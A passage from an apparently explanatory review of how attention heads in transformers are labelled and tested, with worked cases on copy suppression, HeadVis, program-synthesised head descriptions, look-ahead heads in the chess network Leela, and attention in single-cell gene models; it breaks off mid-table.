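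A dataset built around warnings can show high precision but reveals little about recall. To measure recall, a researcher has to start from the positions where the head is active, whatever they contain. A single dataset can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. The sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern did not hold up on other datasets. One reason is that any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

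The usual way of finding heads makes the same mistake easy to make. Researchers typically pick a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name those heads after the task (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*).

### Two labels that changed on ordinary text

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that map a token to the next one in an ordered series, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and named them successor heads. On random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, such a head also formed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers greater than an earlier one. Gould and colleagues sorted the examples using a working definition of each behaviour. The name "successor head" describes only one of these behaviours.

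Ordinary text showed that two labels for another head described the same behaviour. In the indirect-object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name, so it seemed specific to names. Researchers had also found "anti-induction" heads, which suppress the token that an induction head would predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains both findings with one mechanism. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour "love", which has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

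McDougall and colleagues tested this description by deleting everything in the head that it leaves out. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. They then ran the model on ordinary web text and calculated

share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(no head)

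where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. For "no head", they mean-ablated the head's direct effect on the output. If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and reducing it gave 0.023, the description would explain 77 percent of the effect. The actual result was 76.9 percent. This is strong support for a label, although the description does not specify how strongly the head will act in a given context.

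Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation in GPT-2 after an experimenter removes the name movers. Without them, the model no longer strongly predicts the right name, so heads like 10.7 have less to suppress. Two such heads account for 39 percent of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this part of the compensation does not depend on dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

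### HeadVis

Checking a head against ordinary text takes time, so Anthropic built a tool to make it easier. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses it on four heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of all heads, and the user chooses what the axes measure, such as a head's layer, induction score or attention entropy. When the user selects a head, HeadVis shows example texts coloured by attention weight. According to the documentation for *headvis*, Anthropic's public code, the examples come from every tenth of the head's range of activity, so the user sees weak responses as well as strong ones. Other views list the pairs of tokens between which the head attends most and plot its queries, keys and outputs using PCA, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

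The most detailed view breaks down a single attention score, using a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It relies on features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network has learned to pick out. Many have a meaning that people can describe, such as "correct answer". If the state at each position is roughly a sum of features, the score is roughly

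score ≈ Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, uᵢ and uⱼ are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features raised the score. They do not show why other positions received less weight, since the softmax sets each position's weight relative to all the scores. A similar breakdown of the output shows what the head copied.

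In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced versions of HeadVis for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads on the website Neuronpedia. Anyone who wants the breakdown into features for their own model needs a set of features trained for that model.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In a poem, one head that looked like an ordinary induction head matched words by sound. It responded most strongly at "gleam", which had not occurred before, and attended to the line break after "dream". The breakdown of its attention paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as any induction head would.

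Luger and colleagues also found heads that match opposites, kinship terms, the first items of two lists, and words across languages. The standard induction score counts only exact repeats, so it underestimates these heads.

Earlier work had labelled a head in an early layer a "line width" head because it attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track line length. On general text, the head also attended from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer had split the word, as in "interpret" and "ability", and it connected the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the PCA plots, and most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at fitted at least one of them.

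The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and the feature breakdowns suggested that the head handles all of them. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one at a time in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the example texts nor the breakdowns had shown this limit.

Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, such as "1945" when the question asks when the Second World War ended. They said they did not generally expect a head to have only the role it played in the prompt they studied. Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads and found that none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

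The head seems to help the model repeat something from the context. When the model is about to produce content that matches something it has marked as relevant, the head attends to the marked content. This happens, for example, in a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. The head always does something similar to copying, but different features drive its attention in each case. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

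The head could therefore have one general behaviour or many that follow the same template. PCA did not settle this, because the activations formed a single cloud. Luger and colleagues then compared features after passing them through the head's key matrix. Several features for relevant content, which are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, ended up close together. For the "line width" head's year behaviour, by contrast, the closest features were all about years. These results favour a single behaviour, but Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. They also have no description precise enough to check against the rest, and almost any token can seem to fit a label as broad as "attends to relevant content" after the fact.

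A head in a middle layer attended mostly between places, people and teams, but the obvious relation between them did not explain the pattern. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to items that do not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had ignored which country each city was in, this would have happened about 20 percent of the time.

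The head's query and key matrices explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). After the head applies these matrices, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign cities, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

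On real text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others connected places in the same region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the effect depends on more than whether the countries differ. The 98 percent result establishes one regularity in the head's attention, but not how much of the head's activity fits it or what the head writes when it attends.

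### Whether the head is the right unit

If one head does three unrelated jobs, a single label won't describe it well. Luger and colleagues would prefer to divide an attention layer into "attentional features", each with one behaviour, that together reproduce what the layer does. Nobody knows how to do this yet, partly because there are few well-understood examples.

Heads pose problems that neurons do not. A head can write in many directions, so the "line width" head could write the results of its three jobs separately, and later components could distinguish them without help from other heads. A neuron in an MLP block writes in only one direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. One behaviour may also be spread across several heads that make little sense individually, which is called attention superposition.

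The team at Anthropic has become more cautious about superposition. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, described significant evidence for it. They trained artificial features to imitate an attention layer. When each feature could use only one head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This shows that features spread over several heads fit the layer better, but it does not identify a behaviour spread this way. Luger and colleagues still suspect that such behaviours exist, but have no confirmed example from a real language model.

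Jermyn and colleagues thought the main open question was why models attend where they do. The feature breakdowns now explain this for individual pairs of positions, but they cannot reveal a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which depends on competition between positions. Some behaviours, which might include the answer-selection head's, may also be too complex to describe with a few directions. Several current methods would split even simple copying into many features because they allow each feature only one output direction.

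### Describing heads as programs

A program makes a more exact label than a phrase, because anyone can run it on new text and compare its output with the head's attention. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write such programs for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, the language model received a summary of the strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and wrote a Python function that predicts the whole attention pattern from the text alone. It revised the function once after being shown where its predictions were best and worst.

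Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the real attention weight between two positions, Â is the program's prediction, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. In the earlier log example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a program that put all the weight on the warning would score 0.67 / (1 + 0.24 + 0.09), or 0.50. Since each row of weights sums to 1, an IoU of 0.69 means that the program puts about 82 percent of the weight in the right place.

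For each head, Hayes and colleagues then chose the best-fitting program from all those written for the model's heads. The mean IoU of these programs was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B. BERT's heads, which attend in both directions, were harder to fit. An appendix gives lower means for two of the models, along with the scores of the programs written for each head.

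| Model | Mean IoU of the program written for the head | Mean IoU of the best program | Heads for which another head's program fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 0.28 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

The last column shows that for 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads, a description based on some other head's attention was more accurate than the description based on the head's own. Hayes and colleagues see this as evidence that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. But we can learn little from such a program about what distinguishes any one head, which is a reason for caution about labels in general.

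Many of the best programs attend mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. Suppose a head puts 85 percent of its weight there and the other 15 percent on something specific, such as linking a verb to its object. A program that always chooses the first token would score 0.85 / 1.15, or 0.74, without describing the specific behaviour. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but a baseline that always picks the first token would have been more informative.

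### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with the programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the best-fitting heads. The programs determined only where each head attended, so its own value and output matrices still determined what it wrote. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by as little as 16 percent on average, or about 0.15 nats per token. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of the heads had been replaced.

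The wrong programs are a weak control because they can make a normally idle head write large amounts of irrelevant content. Setting the heads' contributions to zero is a more informative control. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than replacing the heads with their own programs, at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the easiest heads to describe in TinyLlama are largely attention sinks that the model can almost do without.

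On six question-answering tests, performance did not drop significantly when programs replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads, and the paper infers that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads gave nearly the same test results as replacing them, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model answers equally well without a head, its answers cannot show that a program has captured the head's function. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, although part of the programs' advantage there may come from preserving a constant output that zero ablation removes.

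### Writing a label that can fail

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) shows how a close fit can support the wrong label. Balogh looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has occurred before. He compared them to Bloom filters, data structures that never miss a stored item but give more false alarms as they fill up. Head 3.0 matched the theoretical curve for false alarms with an R² of 0.99. But the texts with more distinct tokens had also been longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head gave false alarms for 100 percent of new tokens, even when the text contained only five distinct tokens. He withdrew the label because the head attended to everything that came before.

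Three other heads passed the control. Two of them gave false alarms at most 4 percent of the time, even with 180 distinct tokens. This supports the label "detects repeated tokens", but a classical Bloom filter of that size could not get the rate nearly that low. The third, head 1.11, fitted the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 1.0. But the fit used only five points, three of them at 100 percent, so many other curves that level off would also fit.

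*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) offers a practical way to score a label. It treats each rule as a prediction of whether a feature of a head's output will be active, and measures precision and recall on examples not used to find the rule. The feature is inactive in half of these examples, so a rule that always predicts activity cannot score well. But the other half are the examples where the feature is most active, so the scores do not cover weak responses.

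When two labels fit the original data equally well, researchers need examples for which the labels predict different behavior. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender or represent gender directly. Both interpretations are reproducible, and researchers can tell them apart only by testing their predictions on unfamiliar data.

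A head's presence can predict how a model will behave on new data even when removing the head has no effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify strings of brackets using data that fitted two rules, one that only counts brackets and one that checks whether they are properly nested. The string ")(" passes the first rule but fails the second. Models with certain heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, yet in one setting, removing those heads did not change the models' behaviour. A head's label should therefore specify whether the head is necessary for a behaviour or only predicts it.

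For the press model, the engineer could replace "attends to warnings" with a more exact label: "If an overheating warning occurs in the last 50 entries, the head gives it at least half of the attention weight and raises the logit of an overheating fault. Otherwise, no entry except the first gets more than a fifth of the weight." The engineer can test the first sentence by moving the warning to different positions and the second by sampling logs at random. If warnings are rare, the label "attends to rare entries" could fit the same results. To tell the two labels apart, the engineer could replace the warning with an equally rare door code. If the head attends to the door code just as strongly, the label about warnings is wrong.

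## Worked case: chess heads said to anticipate future moves

Some labels describe a head as dealing with future events. The most thoroughly tested ones come from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a leading chess engine built around a transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that this transformer has learned to look ahead, meaning that it uses information about later moves to choose the next one. The paper also identifies attention heads that carry this information.

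### What "anticipates" has to mean

A head that attends to warnings can help a model predict faults simply because faults often follow warnings. If "anticipates the event" is to mean more than this, four conditions must hold:

- The network's activity contains information about the future event.
- The head moves this information to a position where it can affect the output.
- The output depends on the information that the head moves.
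- Simpler cues do not explain these results.

No head can attend to the future, though the label also suggests that this one does. In an event model with a causal mask, a head can carry information about a coming fault only if the network inferred it from past events. Leela has no causal mask, but its input is only the present board, with one token for each of the 64 squares. A "future" square in the chess studies is a square on the present board where a piece will land later. A large attention weight on that square may therefore reflect something about the present, such as the fact that no piece defends the square.

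### Choosing the puzzles

Leela normally uses a tree search to try out sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers with 24 heads each. A similar network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. The logit of each move depends only on the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the move's target). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares of those moves.

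The experiments start from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and an annotated best line of play. Every turn counts as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The experiments test whether the network uses information about the rook's later move to h4 when it chooses the knight's move to g6.

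Many puzzles have solutions that look good without any look-ahead. The paper filtered these out using a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the set only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was largely forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained.

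They also used the weak network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10 percent while the weak network's log odds for it dropped by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's predictions least. The altered board therefore differs from the original in a detail that matters for the solution but that a simple evaluation mostly misses.

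### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board and replaced its activity on one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered board. Replacing the activity on the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest of 61 effects sets a demanding baseline.

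The most important square changes with depth. In the main example, it is the altered square (h6) in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. Only attention heads can move information between squares, so one or more heads must connect h4 to g6.

The patching result shows that something about h4 matters, but not what. It could be that a rook will land there, or only that the square is badly defended. To find out whether the activity identifies the third move, they trained a probe that estimates the probability of each square y being its target:

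Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the targets of the first and third moves, h_y is the network's state on square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe scores a pair of squares the way an attention head compares a query with a key. On puzzles held out from training, it found the right square 92 percent of the time after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15 percent.

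Training has therefore made the third move's target much easier to read from the network's state. But the random copy is a weak control, because any network that plays decent chess probably represents which squares are weak and which pieces can attack them, and a probe might predict the target from that. A probe on a trained network that cannot solve the puzzles would be a stricter test. The probe also receives the first move's target, and its high accuracy depends on the puzzles having a single forced line.

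### Head L12H12

Jenner and colleagues then patched the output of one head at a time. Of the network's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the main example, this is the weight with which g6 attends to h4.

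They set only this entry to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move dropped by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than removing the whole head would be, because it identifies which connection within the head matters.

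In most puzzles, though, the loss was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the only route for this information. Other heads may do the same job, and some puzzles may not depend on the information.

### Piece-movement heads

L12H12 can pass on a useful third move only if the network can identify that move as good. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. They suggest that such heads help the network compute what a piece could do from its future square, such as a rook on h4 giving checkmate.

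To test this, they blocked all information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that makes that move, except to the square where the piece starts. This exception let the network still represent the move itself. In 60 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move dropped by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

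The comparison with other pieces shows that the third-move square does not matter equally in every head. The 60 percent effect is not comparable with the 10 percent for L12H12, because blocking a square in 29 rook heads removes more than 1,800 entries instead of one. This test also used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move.

Leela's input already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, which makes the heads' patterns less surprising. The paper also notes that these heads probably have many simpler uses. A head that shows which squares a rook attacks would be useful in any position, so "looks ahead for rooks" would be a poor general label for it.

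### Where the label stops fitting

The first three conditions hold for many of the selected puzzles, but the fourth is harder to establish. The filter excludes cues that a network with 390,000 parameters can use, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters. It could have learned many typical combinations, including which rook move tends to follow which knight sacrifice. Recalling one would make the third move readable and important to the output, even if the network never worked out the consequences of the first move. Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm in enough detail to rule this out.

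They also found no similar effect for the opponent's reply. This is a gap in the account, since the third move is only possible if the opponent plays the second. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target from 47 percent to 83 percent. In these puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that just moved, often because the player has sacrificed it. The effects were generally much stronger here than in the other 17 percent. When the first two targets differed, zeroing the key entry in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 entries, the reverse of the main result. The paper suggests that the head may do something else in those positions.

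L12H12 moves information between two squares that are on the board at the same moment, and the information moves forward through the network, from the input of layer 12 to its output. The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", but the order in time comes from the annotated solution. A more exact label would be "When the opponent can capture the piece that has just moved, L12H12 often copies information from the target of the player's following move to the target of the immediate one." Unlike "anticipates future moves", this label implies that the effect should be weak when the opponent cannot capture that piece.

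### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each set's label has one digit per move, and moves with the same digit share a target square. The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. The table shows which heads had strong effects when Cruz patched them in three-move puzzles.

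| Set | What happens | Heads with strong effects |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on the same square | L11H10, L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that just replied | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

Even within set 112, L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, seems to carry similar information in longer lines, mainly those without a checkmate. These differences were not visible in the average over all puzzles.

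The fifth move's target also mattered in many puzzles, though the size of the effect depended on the pattern. It was strong in set 11223, weaker in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. In set 11223, the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the pattern of set 112 two turns later, and L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's target. Cruz infers that the head responds to a pattern of squares rather than to a particular turn. There are exceptions, such as set 12334, where the head mostly carried information from the third move although the hypothesis predicted the fifth.

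The paper's claim that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead has much weaker support. Patching the seventh move's target had only a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. As in the earlier study, the opponent's moves had no clear direct effect when they had their own target squares, although probes could identify them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The paper proposes testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, which could help because stored combinations would often no longer apply.

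A head's importance can also depend on the player rating given to the model. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with all weights fixed, made the important heads 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper on average for moves that attack the king and queen at once. Heads found to be important at one rating may therefore not be the important ones at another.

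### Two lines at once

Looking ahead along one line of play is different from search, which compares several lines. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30 percent each, and in which the continuation after each move was largely forced. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the analysis contained 36 to 111 puzzles.

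Patching the third-move target of line B often raised the odds of first move A, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. The result suggests that information about both is present and affects the output. But it doesn't show that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to 1, so making one move less likely always makes others more likely.

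Suppose move A has a probability of 50 percent, move B has 45 percent and all other moves together have 5 percent. If patching lowers only B's logit, by enough to halve B's share before the softmax rescales the total, A's probability rises to 50 / (50 + 22.5 + 5), or about 65 percent, even though A's own logit has not changed. Measuring A's logit would show whether a patch affected A directly.

Other results suggest that the network handles the lines mostly in parallel. In these puzzles, L12H12 carried information within each line but not between lines, though it connected different lines in some hand-made positions with two checkmates. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network into features and traced which features supported each candidate move. They also found largely parallel pathways for different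 moves.

### Right moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because for a wrong answer they would not know which line of moves to look for. All their evidence of look-ahead therefore came from puzzles where Leela found the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) examines cases where the network gets the answer wrong.

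They used a version of the logit lens, a method for reading a prediction from the middle of a network. It sets everything that later layers would add to zero and passes the state through the usual output step. This showed which move Leela would have chosen after each layer. In one puzzle, the right move was to sacrifice a rook by capturing on g4:

| Move | After layer 10 (%) | After layer 12 (%) | After layer 13 (%) | Final output (%) |
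|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (right) | 88.0 | 86.9 | 61.0 | 12.1 |
| Rook to f1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.9 | 40.4 |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 23.0 |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 that passed filters similar to those of the original study, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the correct earlier moves had been played.

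In another forgotten puzzle, the right move was a queen capture that already had a probability of 62.9 percent after the first layer, probably because the early layers tend to favor captures. An early lead therefore doesn't by itself show that the network computed the solution, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Look-ahead counted as present if patching the target square did more damage than 95 percent of patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles that could be tested, 85.9 percent met this standard.

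They also tested whether the right move's lead depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They cut the connection from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, either in L12H12 alone or in both L12H12 and L13H3, a head that partly backs it up.

| What they cut | Right move lost its lead (%) | Log odds fell by more than 1 (%) |
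|---|---|---|
| The connection in L12H12 | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| The connection in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5 | 1.7 |

The differences from the controls are large, so look-ahead contributed to many of these intermediate solutions. But the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles even with both connections cut. Other heads may have carried the information, or the move may have led for simpler reasons. So "look-ahead operates normally" is a fair description of the forgotten puzzles as a group, but not necessarily of each one.

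### What overrides the solution

In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention block, so the final feed-forward block must have changed the answer. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was a sacrifice or began a line that included one, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play.

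To measure this, they used terms from the evaluation function of an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the term. If a policy gives 60 percent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40 percent to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 12 − 4 = 8. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured the player's own safety.

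They then changed the network's state after layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to countering the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela chose the right move in 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. This figure is less decisive than it looks because Leela had, by definition, failed every one of these puzzles, so a change could only raise the score. Most of the solutions are also the kind of aggressive move that the steering favours.

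A general set of 10,000 puzzles is a better test because steering could also hurt performance there. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. When the steering strength was chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Steering in random directions had much less effect. However, with steering Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in which the right move had never ranked first at any layer, so steering does more than restore right moves that later layers had overridden. The evidence supports a preference for safe play as one cause of the errors, but the study does not identify the neurons responsible.

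Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in the newer network. In one position, the network gave 28.8 percent to a move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8 percent to another move. They traced this to an excessive weight on defending a pawn. This independently supports the explanation, though it comes from a detailed study of a single position.

The preference is usually useful. The layer that discards many brilliant sacrifices also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions cut off at different layers, the version that ended after layer 13 was rated 1,670, while the full network was rated 2,268.

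The training goal does not seem to cause the forgetting either. Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution.

### From mechanism to behaviour

A model can give the wrong answer even when a head carries the right information and the output depends on it. Suppose a sacrifice is the correct move, and it starts with the same logit as a quiet move. The look-ahead head adds 2 to the sacrifice's logit, but a later layer adds 3 to the quiet move's, so the network plays the quiet move. Removing the look-ahead head would still lower the odds of the sacrifice, so an ablation would correctly show that the head matters.

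To predict the move, a researcher would also need to know what the other components add and how strongly. The results for L12H12 therefore support a claim about one contribution to Leela's choice, but not that Leela plays the move its look-ahead favours. For the same reason, a wrong move is not good evidence that look-ahead is missing. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one network.

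The same thing could happen in the press model. A head might carry reliable information about a coming fault to the last entry of the log, while a later layer favours the forecast "normal operation" because faults are rare. The engineer would not see this problem by studying only the faults that the model predicted correctly, and so should also run the tests on faults that it missed.

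## Worked case: gene-regulation heads in single-cell models

Biologists have often read attention between genes as a map of which genes control which. This is easier to check than most claims about attention heads, because laboratories can reduce a gene's activity and measure which other genes change. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, checked it in scGPT and Geneformer, two widely cited models of single cells. The study gives strong evidence that attention adds nothing to simple predictions of which genes will change, but its experiments on removing heads are much weaker.

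### What the models learn from

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how strongly one cell expresses, or uses, each of thousands of genes. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on such measurements from tens of millions of cells, with one token per gene.

scGPT receives each gene with its expression level and learns to fill in levels that are hidden from it. Geneformer receives only a ranked list of genes and learns to name the missing ones. The ranking compares each gene with its own typical level, as Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*. The top places therefore go to genes that are unusually active in that cell, not to genes that are highly active everywhere.

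A gene regulatory network links transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes, to their targets. Neither model's training data includes this network. The data show which genes are active together, which can happen for many reasons. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (2026) points out that two genes may share a regulator, respond to the same signal or be typical of the same cell type.

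Attention still looked like a natural place to find regulation because in these models it links pairs of genes, as a regulatory network does. A model that had learned that gene A controls gene B could use A to fill in B. According to *scPRINT* (2025), which presents a model built to predict gene networks, scGPT's method averages attention over the last layer's heads and over many cells, then compares normal cells with cells in which an experimenter has altered a gene.

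Reviews still present this as a way to infer networks. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* (2026) cites as evidence the overlap between scGPT's top 20 genes and the known targets of one transcription factor, BHLHE40. As with protein contacts, this overlap needs to be compared with a base rate, because some genes respond to almost any disturbance and could fill a top 20 for many transcription factors.

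### Attention, correlation and variance

Kendiukhov used published experiments on K562, a line of leukaemia cells, in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time with CRISPRi. The main test covers 280 of these genes. For each, the task is to identify which of 1,999 other genes changed their expression, and on average about 56 did.

To score a pair of genes, Kendiukhov ran the largest Geneformer model on 2,000 untreated cells and averaged the attention weight between the two genes across all cells and the 18 heads of a layer. The main analysis used layer 13 because its attention had best matched known regulation in separate brain-tissue data. The attention weights served as the prediction; Geneformer never processed a treated cell or predicted an experiment's result itself.

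The table compares attention with simpler scores by how often a gene that changed outranks one that did not (AUROC).

| Score | Depends on which gene was turned down? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at layer 13 | Yes | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | Yes | 0.703 |
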